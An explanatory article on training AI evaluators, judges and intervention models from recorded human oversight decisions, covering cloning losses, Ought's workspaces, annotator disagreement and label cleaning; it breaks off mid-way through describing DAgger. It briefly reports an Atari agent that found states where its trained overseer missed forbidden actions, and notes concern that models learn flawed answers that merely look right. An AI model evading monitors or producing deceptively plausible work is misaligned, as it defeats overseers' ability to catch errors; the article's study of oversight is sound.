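# Training AI evaluators and overseers on recorded human demonstrations in restricted tasks

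## What it means to train an evaluator on recorded human actions

Training an evaluator on recorded human actions means collecting many records of people checking an AI system's work on one narrow task, then fitting a machine-learning model to those records. Each record shows what the person saw and what they did in response, such as pointing out an error in a summary or stopping a program before it deleted a file. Developers depend on people for such checks, and they hope that on new cases the model will do what the person would have done.

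An evaluator here is any person or model that judges the quality or safety of another system's work. An overseer is an evaluator that can also block, correct or reject the work. The system being evaluated is usually a large language model, which generates text, or an agent, which is a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as clicking through websites or editing code.

### Why human evaluation is the bottleneck

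The shortage of reviewers is easy to see in software companies, where AI tools now write code faster than colleagues can read it. The preprint *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its size. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. The share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. In effect, the company had handed much of its evaluation to automated tools because changes would otherwise have waited longer for review. Reversals of merged code did not become more common, though He and colleagues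 caution that this measure misses many defects.

Training needs even more judgements than deployment does. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using a score that rewards some outputs over others. A program learning the video game Pong, for instance, gains a point when it wins a rally and gradually plays more of the strokes that win. It may take 100 million steps to learn. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible for a person to watch them all, and in their own experiments the human watched for about four and a half hours.

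Expert attention also costs money. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by an oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour. Another preprint, *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), notes that builders of agent benchmarks still fall back on experts who spend minutes on each attempt.

The problem is harder when the evaluator has the time but can't tell whether the work is good. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worried that a model whose evaluators check carelessly may learn to produce answers that look right but contain systematic flaws. Recording evaluators doesn't obviously help. A model that copies a person's judgements can produce them faster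 and at lower cost, but copying doesn't give it knowledge of flaws that the person never noticed.

### What a record contains

A recorded demonstration pairs what a human evaluator saw with what the evaluator then did. It can be small, as in an example from the 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI.

- Shown to the person: a short story about a quiet king who turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", a request to summarise the setting, and an answer that places the story in a medieval kingdom.
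- What the person did: marked the answer as flawed and wrote that it should mention that the setting is a video game.
- Stored: the story, the request and the answer, together with the mark and the written sentence.

The sentence the human writes is a critique, which states a specific flaw in a piece of work. During training, the model receives the story, request and answer only as input and learns to predict the words the human supplied.

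A record can contain much less than this. In the 2017 experiments, Saunders and colleagues stored the state of the game, the action that the game-playing program proposed, and whether the human blocked it, but not the reason. The human never had to define an unacceptable action, which is much of the method's appeal, because people can often recognise a dangerous move that they would struggle to describe in a rule.

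A single moment in an agent's work may mean little without what came before. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one attempt at a task, such as every page a web agent opened and every button it clicked while looking for a flight. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 trajectories from 20 people working alongside a web agent. At each step, their software logged the action, who took it, the time and a snapshot of the page, so the moment when a person took over became a training label.

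### The three jobs

A trained model can help a human evaluator. In 2022, people who were shown critiques written by models found about 50% more flaws. The evaluator still decides which criticisms are right. A worthless critique mostly wastes the time it takes to dismiss, but a plausible wrong one could do more harm.

A model can also grade in the human's place. Such a model, called a judge, gives a verdict or score on finished work. Gan and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, with four billion parameters, to read a text rendering of an agent's trajectory and output either success or failure. No person has to look at the individual case, and a wrong verdict passes directly into whatever uses it, such as a benchmark result or another model's training data.

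The remaining job is to intervene while an agent works, by deciding before it acts whether to let the action through, block it or call a human. An intervention model has less to go on than a judge, because the consequences haven't happened yet. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on coding agents, cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and was beyond recovery around step 12. The first visible sign of failure came only around step 16. An intervention model that waited for that sign would be too late, although a judge with the whole trajectory could use it.

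### Copying, scoring and prompting

The most direct way to use the records is behavioural cloning: supervised training of a model to reproduce the recorded human action in each recorded situation. Given the Minecraft story and the faulty summary, the model should produce the sentence about the video game. In symbols, if $s_i$ is what the evaluator saw in record $i$ and $a_i$ is what the evaluator did, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximise

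$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the human's action.

Learning a score from preferences needs a different kind of record, in which a person compares two outputs, such as two critiques of the same summary, and picks the better one. The person doesn't have to write a good critique, only recognise the better of the two. The model then learns to give each output a number $r$, commonly by treating the probability that a person prefers A to B as $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning can then train a model to produce high-scoring outputs, including ones that no person in the data wrote. Some methods skip the separate score and train directly on the pairs. Zhao and colleagues did this, after a first round of plain copying, to improve the advice that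 accompanies an intervention.

Copying and scoring overlap. A model trained to copy yes-or-no answers assigns a probability to each, and Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)) is itself a score. The difference is whether the model learned to score from labels on single items or from choices between pairs.

Developers can also skip the human record and ask a general model to judge. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this with an oversight prompt. Before every irreversible action, the supervising model receives the agent's task, its tools, its steps so far and the pending action, and must answer either "proceed" or "intervene" with a replacement action. According to the prompt, needless interference and missed mistakes both count against the supervisor. The prompt contains no example of a human supervisor's decision, so how the model balances these errors depends on its earlier training and on how it interprets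 the warning.

Models prompted to act as judges can perform poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with human ratings and found correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340. The models correlated better with each other (0.531) than with the human raters, and both scored too generously. Both are much weaker than the strongest model of 2026, so this is evidence about small models as judges rather than about prompting in general.

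Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a hybrid method in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interviewed experts, turned their reasoning into written standards, and revised an automated judge until it reproduced expert labels. They report that it did much better than an uncalibrated frontier model at judging the quality of news sources. The whitepaper comes from Forum AI, a company that develops such judges, so the comparison is worth repeating independently.

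### Two kinds of error

A miss is bad work or a harmful action that the evaluator lets through, such as a summary with an invented date that a judge passes as correct. A false alarm is acceptable work or a safe action that the evaluator flags, such as a harmless click that an intervention model blocks. Overall accuracy counts both errors together and can mislead badly when one outcome is rare.

In the test set of Guo and colleagues' web-agent data, for example, people intervened at 37 of the 251 steps. The counts below are calculated from the rates Guo and colleagues report.

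| Evaluator | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, in 214 other steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B after training on the records | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | about 188 | 23.9% |

Training on human records raised Gemma's accuracy by 61.4 percentage points, but a rule of never intervening does equally well. Before training, the model interrupted almost everywhere, and the training mainly stopped it from doing so. It still missed 29 of the 37 moments when a person stepped in. Whether that beats the prompted Gemini model depends on how bad a miss is compared with an interruption. For an action that can't be undone, many people would prefer Gemini's 74 false alarms.

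(A miss here means failing to predict that a person would intervene. Some of those people were correcting an error and others were expressing a preference, so it doesn't always mean that harm got through.)

### Disagreement and change

Counting errors requires a correct answer, and with human evaluators the correct answer is often just what one person said. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often evaluators give the same label to the same item, often with a correction for chance. The correction matters because two reviewers who each approve 90% of items at random will agree 82% of the time. Common corrected measures, such as kappa, equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

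Agreement between experts can fall well short of a perfect score of 1. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts rated on a five-point scale whether eligibility criteria were equivalent in 160 items, and their agreement with one another ranged from 0.531 to 0.823. An automated judge built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 0.694 agreement with the experts, which is within the human range. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the judge's agreement fell to 0.292, with a very wide spread. When human evaluators disagree like this, their records contain contradictory demonstrations, and a model trained to imitate them will tend towards a blend of their judgements or towards those of whoever labelled the most.

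Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is trained on and the cases it handles in use, as when a model that learned to supervise a beginner at a game later has to supervise a skilled player. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists one form of it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned behaviour. The problem is usually described for a learner that acts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a small mistake takes the learner into a situation that the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes a larger mistake, and so on.

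An evaluator that only grades finished work doesn't drift in this way, because its verdict on one item doesn't affect the next. Its problem is that the system it evaluates changes. In the 2017 work, the game-playing agent kept learning, and in the game Road Runner it found situations in which the trained overseer failed to detect a forbidden action.

### From Atari games to web agents

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces behavioural cloning to work by Pomerleau in 1988 and by Sammut and colleagues in 1992. The recorded person was typically performing a task, such as driving. Copying the person who supervises is a later idea. The 2017 Atari experiments are an early example with deep learning, in which the trained overseer blocked every forbidden action in two of the three games.

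In May 2018, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, proposed automating deliberation by training on "recorded human actions in cognitive workspaces", meaning small reasoning steps that people take in short, isolated sessions. The first stage would involve no learning. Software would store each human action and reuse it when the same context came up again. In the next stage, a trained imitator would act in new contexts. It would have to detect when it couldn't predict what the person would do and abstain, because each action feeds the next and even a low rate of wrong actions can cascade. Ought reported that, in a side project on predicting people's slow, considered judgements, its researchers had so far struggled to predict anything non-trivial.

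By 2022, language models could imitate written judgements well enough for people to use the results. William Saunders, first author of the Atari paper, also led OpenAI's work on critiques, which used tens of thousands of human-written critiques, corrections and related judgements.

Research in 2026 has turned to agents, and it often uses recorded human actions less directly than the name suggests. A February preprint by Guo and colleagues stays closest to the original idea, because real people took control when they chose to. Gan and colleagues trained their judge on verdicts, some from experts and some from a trusted automatic check. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, label most of their decision points under human-written guidelines, and human auditors then rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an October preprint, replaces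 the human overseer with a rule-based program. Blind annotation studies check the program's verdicts against human judgement, and training on natural human logs remains future work. The dataset sizes show why such substitutes are attractive. Zhao and colleagues had 5,680 labelled decisions to train on, while Guo and colleagues, who recorded people, had 1,247 steps. People intervened at only about one in eight of those steps.

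## Restricting the task and recording what the human does

A model can copy a decision only if the record includes the reasons for it. In the web-agent study by Guo and colleagues, people asked the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and named one only when they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. The log holds the page, the agent's click and the interruption, but not the preference behind the interruption. Someone with a different preference could see the same click on the same page and have no objection.

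Let $s$ be what the log contains, $a$ the human's action, and $u$ everything else that influenced the person, such as tastes, memories or a conversation with a colleague that morning. Behavioural cloning has access only to $s$ and $a$, so even with unlimited data it can do no better than an average over $u$:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, u).$$

If 30% of shoppers would object to that toothpaste, the best possible clone predicts an objection with probability 0.3 for every shopper. More data makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't reveal which shoppers will object.

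Developers can log more of $u$, or they can narrow the task until $u$ hardly matters. A restricted task has fixed inputs, a short list of allowed actions and a known boundary. It keeps the evaluator to questions like "Do these shoes cost more than the $100 limit in the user's request?", which can be answered from the page and the request. It leaves out questions like "Will the user like these shoes?", which depend mostly on other information.

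### Ought's workspaces

Ought's 2018 design takes this idea nearly as far as it can go. Ought was studying whether people can break complex thinking into small pieces that each make sense without the rest, which it called Factored Cognition. It wanted a style of reasoning that people would endorse, rather than a record of everyday reasoning, and it accepted that making each step explicit would change how people think.

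The procedure goes like this:

1. A person opens a workspace, which holds one question and a scratchpad for notes.
2. The person replies to the question, edits the notes or asks a sub-question. Choosing an action should take a few minutes at most.
3. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different person, who sees the sub-question but not the project it came from.
4. The answer returns to the original workspace, where somebody can use it to reply or to ask something else.
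5. Every workspace has a budget, which the person divides among the sub-questions. The budget controls how large the tree of questions can grow.

Suppose the task is to judge whether a summary of a long company report is accurate. The first person asks, "Does chapter 3 describe a fall in sales?" A second person, who has never seen the summary, opens chapter 3 and replies that it describes slower growth. The first workspace now contains that answer, and whoever picks up that workspace can mark the summary as wrong. The log records all three decisions, each with the information its author had.

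Isolation and the time limit make the log complete. If each person spends only a short time on a workspace (15 minutes in Ought's example) and everything that passes between people is in writing, nobody can slowly build up a private understanding that isn't in the log, so there is much less $u$ in the notation above.

The chapter in the example is too long to paste into a question, so the first person sends a pointer, a reference that the recipient can open. People can also pass pointers along without opening them. Without pointers, nobody could ask about a whole book or answer with a long essay.

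Ought then treats the human as a stateless map from contexts to actions. A context is a frozen copy of a workspace, and "stateless" means that the action depends only on that copy, not on what the person did earlier. A separate rule, the transition function, takes the context and the action and produces the next contexts. Asking a sub-question produces two contexts, the old workspace with a reference to the pending sub-question and a new workspace for the sub-question. Each context-action pair is a training example for behavioural cloning.

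In this scheme, Ought pretended that all people are essentially identical so that it could talk about learning a single human policy. This simplification, which Ought called "obviously false", matters a lot for evaluators.

Even with such tidy contexts, early models needed more structure. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes training GPT-2, a small language model, to copy how people break down estimation questions. To estimate the number of cells in a frog, the human demonstration was to find the volume of the frog, find the volume of a cell, and divide. GPT-2 could learn this only from records with separate fields for the formalised question, each quantity and the final formula, and its predictions then matched the human steps 15% of the time. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is out of date, but Ought's method for choosing the format is still useful. It collected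 a little data for different kinds of estimation task, estimated how many times more data it would take to halve the model's error on each, and used these estimates to choose a layout before collecting data in bulk.

### What short, isolated tasks leave out

In principle, workspaces can carry out any computation, because people can use them to follow any algorithm step by step. Ought rightly concluded that if the scheme fails on a problem, it is because people who each work briefly can't come up with the algorithm, not because they couldn't run it.

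Ought's own example of a hard case is a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader has already solved dozens of easier problems and picked up concepts and rules of thumb that a stranger with 15 minutes lacks. Ought suggested writing out explicit knowledge about everything the problem mentions, but it wasn't clear how to do so. Experienced evaluators probably rely on similar knowledge. An engineer who has maintained a program for five years may see at once that a change will cause trouble, and it's hard to imagine a chain of short tasks that would reproduce that judgment.

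A relay experiment in autumn 2018 gives some idea of how much restricting the task can slow people down. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, recruited 103 programmers, each of whom spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem and then handed the notes and code to someone new. In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The comparison wasn't rigorous, because the players were new to the format and 15 of the problems had at most five people in the chain.

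The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug in the code survived to the last player. This is especially discouraging for evaluation, since an evaluator's job is to find such bugs. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents and, a few times, spending all ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Short tasks can therefore work well when someone who understands the whole problem has already divided it into parts.

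### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

In 2019, Ought moved from breaking down the work to breaking down its evaluation. One reason was that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Another was that a machine learning model that imitates people imperfectly will deviate from their demonstrations, and evaluation provides a way to decide which deviations are bad.

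The first version was a game in which a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what the writer of an album review thought of the album. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game with a new judge. Ought reports that one game ran for over two months and took 195 assignments from 22 people without reaching an answer.

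Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert thought was either at least 90% or at most 10% likely to be true. The same expert built the best available case for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true.

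At least four people judged every step. Ought took the estimate at a chosen percentile and passed the step if that estimate was above a threshold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed. The results below come from 51 claims, 49 of which had enough judgements on every step.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
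| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims in between, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold separately for each row, after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances rare. In the bottom row it used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which in practice lets the most sceptical judge veto a step. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy falls to 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Ought doesn't claim that the subclaims helped. The difference between the lower two rows is small, and some of the judges who had subclaims also had more text to read.

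Much of the trouble was disagreement, with estimates for the same step ranging widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false. With one looser setting, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had missed that a key piece of evidence was absent.

The restriction itself causes some errors. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words could reasonably accept the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the review, including a mention that one character had graduated from college. The judge's decision is easy to record and imitate because all its grounds are in the log, but it's wrong, and a perfect clone would be wrong in the same way. So a narrowed task must meet two conditions,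 and it's easy to satisfy one by violating the other. The record must contain what the human used, and the human must see what a correct answer needs.

This experiment used no machine learning, and Ought's staff wrote the claims knowing the experiment's purpose. It's a small test of whether people can do the restricted task at all. Anyone planning to record thousands of demonstrations should run such a test first.

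### What to log

Current projects usually show the evaluator more than 650 characters. In the coding data of Zhao and colleagues, each record keeps the task, everything that happened before the decision, and the exact action that the agent proposed. Guo and colleagues kept a screenshot of each web page together with its accessibility tree, a structured description of the page's elements. A reasonable record for an overseer has these fields:

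| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Context | A frozen copy of everything the evaluator could see |
| Proposed action | What the agent was about to do |
| Human action | The choice from the allowed list, including an explicit "allow" |
| Replacement | What the person did or requested instead |
| Reason | A sentence on why, written at the time |
| Circumstances | A code for the person, the time, and the version of the instructions |
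| Outcome | What happened afterwards, stored apart from the context |

The explicit "allow" is easy to leave out. If a log shows only interruptions, the person may have approved an uninterrupted step or may not have been watching, and training counts both cases as approval.

A person who takes over from an agent may carry out several steps before handing back control. Guo and colleagues count each unbroken run of human steps as one intervention, so a single decision to step in isn't counted several times.

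Outcomes belong in a separate field because the model won't have them when it decides. Zhao and colleagues use what happened next to help label actions, which makes the labels better informed. But hindsight can bring back the toothpaste problem, since a label may then depend on something nobody could have known beforehand. Another limit, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, is that a log shows only the path the agent took. Nobody finds out whether a blocked command would have done damage, or whether an interruption would have saved an agent that carried on and failed.

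### Whose decisions to record

Guo and colleagues had each of their 20 participants do ten tasks from a fixed list and ten of their own choosing. The fixed list let them see how different people handled the same task, and the differences were considerable. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into four styles. Some rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the job themselves, some intervened often and kept swapping control with the agent, and some made short corrections and promptly handed back control.

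Pooling these people's data would train a model to imitate a blend of styles that matches none of them. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of both the training and test data, and trained some models on a single style. Leaving out a group is defensible, but the model then learns how often people intervene only from those who do, so it will probably interrupt a hands-off user too often.

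For a safety task, it seems better to recruit people whose standard is worth copying than to record whoever is available. Ought similarly concluded that a few people needed to work intensively on strategies for its games, after first hoping that good ones would emerge as more participants played.

The people recorded should also know what they are agreeing to. Participants in the web study chose tasks such as sending an email and putting a meeting in a calendar, and a full snapshot of an email or calendar page can expose the details of people who never joined the study. When employees are recorded, the purpose may be to automate part of their job, and they should know this before recording starts. Labeling records with a code for each person makes it possible to find and delete someone's records later, but deletion doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them.

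### Getting enough failures

At the rate in Guo and colleagues' data, collecting 1,000 interventions would require recording around 8,000 steps. Dangerous mistakes are usually much rarer than mistakes like choosing the wrong toothpaste, so collecting as many interventions on them would take many more hours of watching.

One remedy is to search existing logs for moments that already carry a label. Zhao and colleagues wanted examples where an agent should stop and wait for a human because it lacks information or permission that only a human can give. These were scarce in ordinary trajectories, so they took 121 of their 1,243 test cases from conversations in which a coding agent had asked the user a question. This is a clever source of real examples, but it is biased because it includes only cases where the agent noticed that it needed help, and an overseer matters most when the agent hasn't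 noticed.

The alternative is to create failures deliberately. Ought's experts wrote false claims, and contractors have inserted bugs into code to train models that write critiques. Planted errors are reliably labeled because the person who planted them knows where they are. But people plant the errors they can think of, which may not resemble the errors an AI system makes.

Planting also changes how common failures are, and a model trained on the result will raise too many alarms unless somebody corrects its scores. If a fraction $q$ of the training cases were failures, and a fraction $p$ of the cases in use are, then

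$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds from the model} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

Suppose a model trained on data that is half failures gives a case an 80% chance of being bad, or odds of 4 to 1. If one case in eight is bad in actual use, the corrected odds are 4 to 7, a probability of about 36%. The correction assumes that planted failures look like natural ones, which is in doubt, so developers should keep a set of natural cases to check it.

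### Actions alone, or reasons as well

Recording an action takes a second, but writing down the reason for it might take a minute, and someone supervising a live agent may not have that long. Are the reasons useful enough to justify the extra time?

The best-known argument for recording them comes from agents that perform tasks. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained agents in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent follows instructions such as opening a door and picking up a ball. Each record contained the mission $m$, the observation $o_t$ at step $t$, a thought $th_t$ in plain English and the action $a_t$. One part of the model learned to produce the thought, and the other learned to act on it, by minimising

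$$\sum_t \big[-\alpha \log \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1}) - \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)\big],$$

where $\alpha$, set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count. Behavioural cloning keeps only the action term, without the thought as input.

The agents trained on thoughts learned faster than the behavioural clones and solved more test environments by the end of training. They also did better than agents with nearly the same architecture that weren't trained on thoughts, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. The advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks, which would be very useful in an evaluator.

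I'd expect much less from human reasons, though, because of where these thoughts came from.

Hu and Clune generated the thoughts automatically. BabyAI includes a program that solves its puzzles by fixed rules, and they translated the program's internal state into sentences like "open red door to explore" for a million trajectories. Apart from some deliberately added noise, each thought therefore gave the real cause of the action beside it. Human explanations don't always do this. A reviewer may reject a code change on instinct and then write down a respectable reason, and a model trained on the record learns that reason instead of the real one.

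A written reason can also be part of the intervention. In Zhao and colleagues' data, an intervention comes with a short description of the problem and a suggested correction, which the agent reads before trying again. Reasons also help whoever cleans the data tell a slip from a real disagreement, which is impossible from a click alone. A sensible compromise is to ask for one sentence with every intervention and with a random sample of approvals, and to record only the action otherwise.

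### When the evaluators don't agree

People who have the same short list of actions and the same instructions may still make different decisions. In the June 2026 preprint *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil asked three annotators when they would interrupt a coding agent. The agent was a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, fixing a bug in an astronomy library over 56 actions. For each action, the annotators could mark that the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify what it didn't understand. They worked independently and received the same instructions, including one to treat interruptions as the exception.

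One annotator's first pass marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil concluded that the annotator had probably labelled the type of step rather than the need to interrupt, discarded the pass, and had it redone after a clearer briefing. The table uses the new pass. The raw agreement is calculated from the published counts.

| Pair | Actions each flagged | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
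|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 and 6 | 3 | 86% | 0.349 |
| A and C | 8 and 15 | 3 | 70% | 0.092 |
| B and C | 6 and 15 | 0 | 63% | −0.181 |

A and B agreed 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 78% of the time by chance. For all three annotators together, Modgil used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that handles more than two raters, and got 0.047. A common minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Twenty-three of the actions were flagged by at least one annotator, and none were flagged by all three.

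The annotators agreed no better on what kind of interruption was needed. Alpha was 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106, worse than chance, for "clarify". One annotator never used "pause", so agreement on that label couldn't be usefully measured.

This is one trajectory and three people, which is too little to show how much evaluators disagree in general. The agent also fixed the bug in the end, so it may not have needed interrupting, and evaluators might agree more about runs that end in disaster. Even so, a developer who had hired only annotator C would have had 15 interruptions and no sign that other annotators would disagree with them. A later erratum withdraws the explanation of a separate result about automatic triggers, but it doesn't change the agreement figures.

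The wording of the question may be part of the problem. "The trajectory looks problematic" leaves a lot to personal judgement. Zhao and colleagues reserve their strongest intervention for cases where the agent needs information, authorisation or access that only a human can supply, and people who disagree about whether a case qualifies can at least point to evidence in the log.

### Cleaning the labels

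Data cleaning should start while the dataset is still small. Several people label the same small batch independently, and if their agreement is near chance, the developer rewrites the task. Ought interpreted the wide spread in its data as a sign that the task was unclear, and suggested starting again with something as simple as arguments about arithmetic.

The developer next looks at the counts for each annotator, where a rate of 53 in 56 is easy to spot. A developer can reasonably send a pass back when the annotator has misunderstood the task, but one who keeps sending passes back until they look right is in effect writing the labels. Setting the grounds for rejection in advance and keeping the rejected pass helps others judge the decision.

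Audits should cover approvals as well as interventions. Checking proposed interventions finds false alarms, like those that the auditors in Zhao and colleagues' project rejected, but only checking a sample of the "allow" labels can find harmful actions that the labeller approved.

Where competent people still disagree, the dataset should keep each person's label. Modgil recommends treating the timing of an intervention as a distribution over annotators rather than a single right answer. A majority vote would erase the difference between a case that everyone found easy and one that divided the annotators, and a model needs that difference to learn when to call a human. Three annotators give a very rough distribution, so it may be worth assigning more annotators to fewer cases.

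Some contamination can't be detected from the labels alone. Ought asked its judges whether they had already seen other parts of the same argument, and dropped the judgements of those who had, because they knew things that weren't in their workspace. Ought's instructions also changed slightly during collection, so the log should record the instruction version.

Researchers should keep test data separate from training data. Neighbouring steps of one trajectory are nearly identical, so Guo and colleagues put whole trajectories into either training or testing. Zhao and colleagues removed training cases that matched their later benchmarks by task, code repository or trajectory. Nobody should revise the test labels after looking at a model's output. Modgil had six actions that at least two annotators had flagged, and could have used them in place of one person's labels. But Modgil had identified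 them only after reviewing what the automatic detectors did, and so declined to rescore the detectors against them.

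## Training methods: imitation, correction and reinforcement

Once the records are clean, a developer has to choose what the training will reward. Most projects start with the simplest choice, which is to reward the model for matching the recorded human. This causes problems when the model reaches situations that no record covers, or when it can't do what the human did.

### The cloning loss

A language model learns to copy one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each record becomes a sequence of tokens, with the context first and the human's action after it. If $x_{ij}$ is token $j$ of record $i$, behavioural cloning minimises

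$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j m_{ij}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 for tokens that belong to the human's action and 0 for all the others. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The zeros are called a mask. The model still reads the masked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Without the mask, training on a web trajectory would mostly teach the model to predict web pages and the agent's clicks, and the evaluator would learn to imitate the agent it is supposed to check. Gan and colleagues use sequences of up to 5,120 tokens and compute the loss on only one token in each. They instruct the model to act as a sceptical auditor, show it the trajectory and end the prompt with "VERDICT:", after which the model must answer SUCCESS or FAIL,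 each of which is a single token for their model.

For a critique, the unmasked part is the human's whole sentence. When a record contains both a verdict and a reason, the reason can outweigh the verdict in the loss. If the verdict takes one token and the reason takes 20, only one of the 21 terms in the loss concerns the verdict, and training mostly teaches the model wording. A developer who cares more about the verdict can give that token a weight above 1.

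Weights can also compensate for rare actions. People intervened at about one in eight steps in the web-agent data of Guo and colleagues, so a model can get a fairly low loss by nearly always predicting "allow". Suppose that in some context the true probability of an intervention is $p$, and that the developer counts every recorded intervention $w$ times. The loss is then smallest when the model predicts

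$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p},$$

which means that the weight multiplies the odds by $w$. With $p = 1/8$ and $w = 7$, the model should predict 1/2.

With unlimited data and a perfect model, this weighting would achieve nothing that a lower threshold couldn't. Flagging every case where $q$ exceeds 1/2 is the same as flagging every case where $p$ exceeds $1/(1+w)$, here 1/8, which is the right threshold if a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. With limited data, the weights matter because they make the model fit the rare cases more closely, though it may memorise the few it has. Gan and colleagues report no class weights for their copying stage. They favour one kind of error later, during reinforcement learning, where the model can lose more reward for rejecting a successful run than for passing a failed one.

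Applying a threshold requires a continuous score, which can be calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to one-word verdicts. If the model gives SUCCESS a probability of 0.60, FAIL 0.20 and all other tokens a combined 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This takes a single pass through the model and always produces a number. Asking a model to reason first and then write down a probability is less dependable. When Gan and colleagues tried that with Claude Sonnet 5, they could extract a probability for only 741 of 1,280 tool-use trajectories.

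### Compounding errors and DAgger

The cloning loss measures how well the model copies people in situations that people reached, but an overseer's mistakes can lead to situations they never reached. Suppose it lets a coding agent install the wrong package at step 10. The people in the records would have stopped the installation, so the records contain no run in which the agent carried on for another 90 steps with the wrong package installed. From step 11 onwards, the overseer is guessing because it was trained on no examples of what people would do there.

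Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the human's choice with probability $e$ per step in familiar situations. The first departure can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case everything after it goes wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most

$$e \times T \times T = eT^2.$$

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces this bound to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who also showed that growth this fast can occur even in an environment with only three states.

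For $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is every step wrong, so it rules nothing out. Direct calculation gives a lower figure. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and a clone that never recovers from its first error gets about 37 steps wrong on average, compared with one for a clone that recovers immediately.

Recovery is what the records fail to teach, because the people in them seldom needed to recover from the model's mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed going back to the human for the missing labels. Their method, DAgger, goes like this:

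1. Train a first model on the recorded demonstrations.
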